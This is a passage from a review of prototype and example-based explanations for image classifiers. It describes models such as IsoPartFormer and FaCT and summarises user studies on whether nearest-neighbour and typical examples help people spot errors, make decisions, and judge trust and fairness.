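where f is the part's representation, P is the class's prototype for that part, w is the share of the object that the part covers and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes zero and anything else lowers the score, so the explanation reports how much each part favours the predicted class over the next three.

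IsoPartFormer classified birds with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a version that let all the parts exchange information. When the researchers removed parts from images, the rank correlation between the actual effects and those predicted by its explanations was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. Its prototypes are learned vectors rather than patches of real photographs. It displays similar parts from training images beside them, but unlike ProtoPNet's projected patches, those images are not used to compute the score.

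*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses inaccurate highlighting by changing the network's layers. For any input x, the layers together multiply x by a single matrix W(x), so the result splits exactly into contributions from individual pixels. A sparse autoencoder inside the network supplies concepts that all classes share. The concepts' contributions add up to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". But the matrix depends on the whole image, so changing one pixel can also change the contributions of the others. The exact sums therefore may not accurately predict how the output would change if part of the image were different.

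Other repairs have narrower aims. Several prototypes of a class can respond to the same part of an object, which makes an explanation repetitive. *OPAL* (2026) keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another, and its five prototypes per class responded to different parts, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends abductive explanations, which give facts about an input that guarantee the prediction, to prototype networks with different measures of similarity. This could help because the few best matches a user normally sees may not be enough to determine the class.

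### The property behind a match

A ProtoPNet user can see exactly how much the similarity to a particular training patch added to a class score. But a contribution of 4.6 from a patch showing a woodpecker's head could be due to the head's red colour, the shape of the beak, the background or the photograph's compression. The convolutional network combines all of these into one vector, so the user cannot tell from the distance between two vectors which features made them similar.

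To find which visual properties make an image match a prototype, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes the image's hue, shape, texture, saturation or contrast and measures how its similarity to each prototype changes. If the similarity drops sharply when the hue changes, colour was probably important to the match. The test covers only these five properties, which do not include JPEG compression.

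## Whether examples help people judge a prediction

Knowing exactly how much a woodpecker prototype added to a class score may not help a birdwatcher decide whether the network got the species right. Only tests with people can settle that, and the result depends on what the test measures. An explanation could help people to:

- predict what a model will do with a new input;
- notice when a prediction is wrong;
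- make better decisions with the model's help;
- trust the model, prefer it or consider it fair.

An explanation can do one of these without the others. In Been Kim's recipe experiment, for example, people sorted recipes more accurately with prototypes but did not prefer them. An explanation that makes people trust a model may even make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

In their 2019 review, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with an adequate user test. Four studies with more than 300 participants each have appeared since, although one had no comparison group that saw no explanations. The shortage extended beyond case-based methods. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 62 papers on explanations, of which 97% stressed that explanations serve a user's need but 41% had not tested theirs with users.

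### Predicting a system's advice

Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether examples teach people how a system behaves. They asked 45 adults without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and choosing whether to take more or less insulin than usual. An invented system gave advice based on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol and temperature. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. The third saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had.

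After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. Rules helped people name the deciding factor, but examples did not. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also acknowledge that people may need more practice to work out a boundary from examples.

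Participants also rated how well they understood the system. These ratings had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how well they predicted its advice, so a questionnaire alone would have been a poor test of understanding.

### Noticing wrong labels

More studies have examined whether people can tell when a model is wrong. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen showed 320 non-specialists images with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap of important pixels. Others saw the three training images from the predicted class whose representations were nearest to the image's. About half of the participants judged images from ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, and the rest judged images of dog breeds.

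| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown examples judged the network's predictions significantly more accurately than people shown GradCAM heatmaps. On dog breeds, however, they were significantly less accurate than people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to how easily people could tell the classes apart. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When it misidentified a dog's breed, the examples often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one.

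The same researchers tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. The groups were very small, but expertise did not seem to remove the advantage of examples.

A follow-up tested whether marking the matching parts helps. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), Giang Nguyen, Taesiri and Anh Nguyen recruited 709 people and again asked them to accept or reject labels, half of which were wrong. One group saw an ordinary network's labels without explanations. Another saw labels from a vote among the 20 nearest training images, and up to five of the images that had the winning label. Two more groups saw labels from classifiers that reorder the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches, with boxes around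 the five best-matching pairs of patches. The last two groups saw the same images as those two, without the boxes.

Plain neighbours made wrong labels harder to notice on photographs of 200 bird species. People who saw them rejected 33.2% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without explanations. People who saw boxes from CHM-Corr, one of the patch-based classifiers, rejected 53.5%. In one case, both classifiers mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxes rejected it.

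Hiding the CHM-Corr boxes lowered overall accuracy on birds from 69.7% to 65.7%. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because both groups saw explanations from the same classifier. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People without explanations did best, at 81.6%, and people with plain neighbours did worst, at 75.8%. These ImageNet results contradict those of 2021, which may be partly because the groups with different classifiers judged different images and different errors.

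In the user study of their own method, Kenny and colleagues also found that highlighting the matching features gave people a more appropriate sense of whether an ambiguous classification was correct. Showing the same kind of cases without highlighting did not have this effect.

### How the share of errors changes the result

The boxes in the bird experiment also made people reject more correct labels. People with CHM-Corr boxes accepted 86.0% of the correct labels, compared with 89.9% for people without explanations. The boxes still raised overall accuracy because people rejected more of the wrong labels, which made up half of the labels in the experiment, far more than in normal use.

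The classifiers' actual accuracy on birds was about 85%. If people had accepted and rejected labels at the same rates with that mix, their accuracy would have been

- without explanations: 0.85 × 89.9% + 0.15 × 41.2% ≈ 82.6%;
- with boxes: 0.85 × 86.0% + 0.15 × 53.5% ≈ 81.1%.

On these figures, the boxes raise accuracy only if more than about 24% of the labels are wrong. This threshold is rough, because people might behave differently if they saw fewer errors. Accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a doctor may be willing to recheck several correct diagnoses to catch one missed tumour.

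The 2021 results on dogs changed for a similar reason. Two-thirds of the labels in that experiment were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the images to fool the network. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown the nearest examples went from among the worst groups to the best, at 82.9%. Automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or only the confidence did worse. Examples tended to make people accept the network's labels, which helps when most of the labels are right and does harm when most are wrong.

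### Typical examples instead of close ones

The nearest cases can make an error look reasonable, as they did when Keane and Kenny's network mistook a 6 for a 0. Such cases may help explain the mistake, but they do not help someone notice it.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, therefore choose examples that are typical of the predicted class. They first build a typical image P of the class by taking the median value of each pixel across its training images. They also find the regions that matter most for recognising the class. For each training image N in the class, they then calculate

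Σ_i ‖M_i ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where M_i is a mask that keeps region i and sets all other pixels to zero, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The three images with the lowest totals become the explanation.

Ford and Keane tested this on 98 native English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they expected participants not to know. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, each with three examples from the predicted class. One group saw the typical examples, and the other saw neighbours from a twin system, which compares contributions to the class score.

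People shown typical examples rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, while people shown ordinary neighbours rated it at 2.83. The two groups rated correct predictions almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. The group with typical examples judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the other group. No group worked without examples, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

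The formula does not include the query, which affects the choice of examples only through the predicted class and perhaps an initial search for candidates. The examples therefore show what the class usually looks like but reveal little about why the network assigned this digit to it. People may find errors more easily with examples that less accurately reflect how the network reached its prediction.

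### Testing people with prototype networks

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The 19 studies, each with 50 participants, also covered two kinds of heatmap. The researchers used bird photographs for the prototype networks and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% and 62.8%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so the figures do not show that the prototypes caused people to believe wrong predictions. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is also close to the 50% expected from guessing.

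In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose which species was right, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the network had classified the bird correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM heatmaps. When the network was wrong, participants' accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%. The researchers did not report results for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree in this case, so it is unclear how well prototypes would help people find the right species after an error.

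People's ratings of how similar patches were also differed from the networks' scores. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's either. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that patches can be close in the representation without looking alike.

The experiments simplified both explanations considerably. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions, but participants judged only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the score for each match and separated the prototypes by class, which many prototype networks don't do. It also says that people's detailed ratings of vague ideas such as similarity are unreliable. Showing the scores might have helped people identify the network's answer, but it would not have made dissimilar patches look similar.

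### Making better decisions with help

Even if people notice some errors, they may not do better than the model alone. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a team in which the classifier labelled the images it was confident about and people judged the rest. On ImageNet, the team with the ordinary network reached 88.6%, compared with 86.1% for the network alone, although its users saw no explanations. The team with plain neighbours reached 87.2%. On birds, teamwork raised accuracy by an average of only 0.02 percentage points. Dividing the work by confidence seems to have mattered more than the explanations.

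In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested whether similar images help people diagnose skin lesions. The 302 participants, from 41 countries, included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They assigned images of lesions to one of seven diagnostic categories, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help.

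When participants saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not improve when they instead saw similar images with known diagnoses, which the same network had retrieved. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They also enlarged fewer of the retrieved images as the test went on, which suggests that they increasingly ignored the images.

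The probabilities gave doctors the network's prediction, while the retrieved images left them to work out a diagnosis themselves, so the study did not test examples as an explanation for a diagnosis. Showing only the probability that a lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy either, probably because it does not distinguish between seven categories. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another way of presenting similar images might work better.

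Probabilities can also mislead. When the researchers changed them to favour a random wrong diagnosis, the median effect on accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.3, and even experts were affected. The researchers did not repeat this test with similar images, which might have led doctors either to doubt the false probabilities or to find them more convincing.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested examples alongside unreliable advice in a second insulin experiment with 45 new participants, in which the system was right only two-thirds of the time. Participants learned this during practice, when they were told after each decision whether it was correct. They then made 30 decisions without feedback.

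People who saw examples and people who saw rules both followed the advice significantly more often than people without explanations, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong, but they counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating good advice from bad. Examples made the advice more persuasive, but the experiment does not show that this led to worse decisions. People who saw examples had the highest average accuracy, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

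### Trust, preference and fairness

People often value explanations that do little to improve their performance. Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. Yet many had just struggled to use the explanations to find the right answer.

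Ford and Keane's typical examples helped people notice errors but did not significantly change their trust in the system, their satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations. The lack of change in trust may be an advantage, since people who can see a system's errors have no reason to trust it more.

Perceived fairness is a separate question, which Binns and colleagues (2018) studied in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They described invented decisions about matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance, all unfavourable to the person concerned. In one, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a previous customer of similar age and driving habits, who had an accident the following year. Other explanations listed the influence of each factor, the changes that would have reversed the decision, or statistics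 about people in the same demographic groups.

The researchers interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none. In the second, 65 people each saw all four kinds. Participants rated whether they understood the process and whether it was fair, among other things. According to *Explaining Models* (Dodge et al., 2019), the ratings showed no conclusive preference, possibly because the explanations came from invented cases and did not all describe the same people.

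Dodge and colleagues therefore used a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and generated all four kinds of explanation for the same defendants. They asked 160 people in the United States to rate the fairness of six predictions each. They chose two of the six because changing only the defendant's recorded race could reverse the prediction. Half of the participants saw a version of the model adjusted to reduce racial bias.

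Participants tended to rate these two predictions as less fair than the others. The gap was larger when explanations covered the individual case, using similar people or the changes that would reverse the prediction, than when they described the model in general. It was largest when participants were told outright that a different race would have changed the result. But the researchers found no significant evidence that this kind of explanation was especially good at exposing bias in the unadjusted model.

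A case-based explanation could show that a prediction was doubtful only indirectly, when few of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome. A low fairness rating does not necessarily count against such an explanation, because making people object to the prediction is useful if the evidence for it is weak or the model is biased.

### Why the results differ

Examples seem to help mainly when people can see the feature that separates the classes. Most people can tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater after seeing a few lorikeets, but similar dog breeds or birds require closer attention. Boxes around matching patches can direct that attention, which would explain why the boxes helped with birds but made little difference on ImageNet. People do not always need to know the subject in advance, since typical examples helped them judge digits in a script they were not expected to know.

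How much examples help also depends on the task. To reject a wrong label, people need only spot one visible mismatch. The doctors in Tschandl and colleagues' study had to choose among seven diagnoses, so noticing that a lesion differed from one retrieved image was not enough. Predicting a system's advice in new situations is harder still, because people have to work out a general rule from a few cases.

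The 2021 and 2022 experiments, like Ford and Keane's, showed examples from only the predicted class, so people could not see when similar cases came from other classes. If eight of a bird's 20 nearest training images showed flycatchers, seven showed phoebes and five showed several other species, a viewer in the 2022 experiment would have seen five flycatchers and no phoebes. The 40% confidence would have been the only hint that many of the nearest images showed other species.

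Van der Waa and colleagues included a case with different advice, and people still followed the system more often. But the system's past advice had been right in both of their examples, so the contrasting case gave people no reason to doubt it. A phoebe that looked more like the query than any of the flycatchers did would be a much clearer warning. None of these experiments compared the same explanations with and without such a case.
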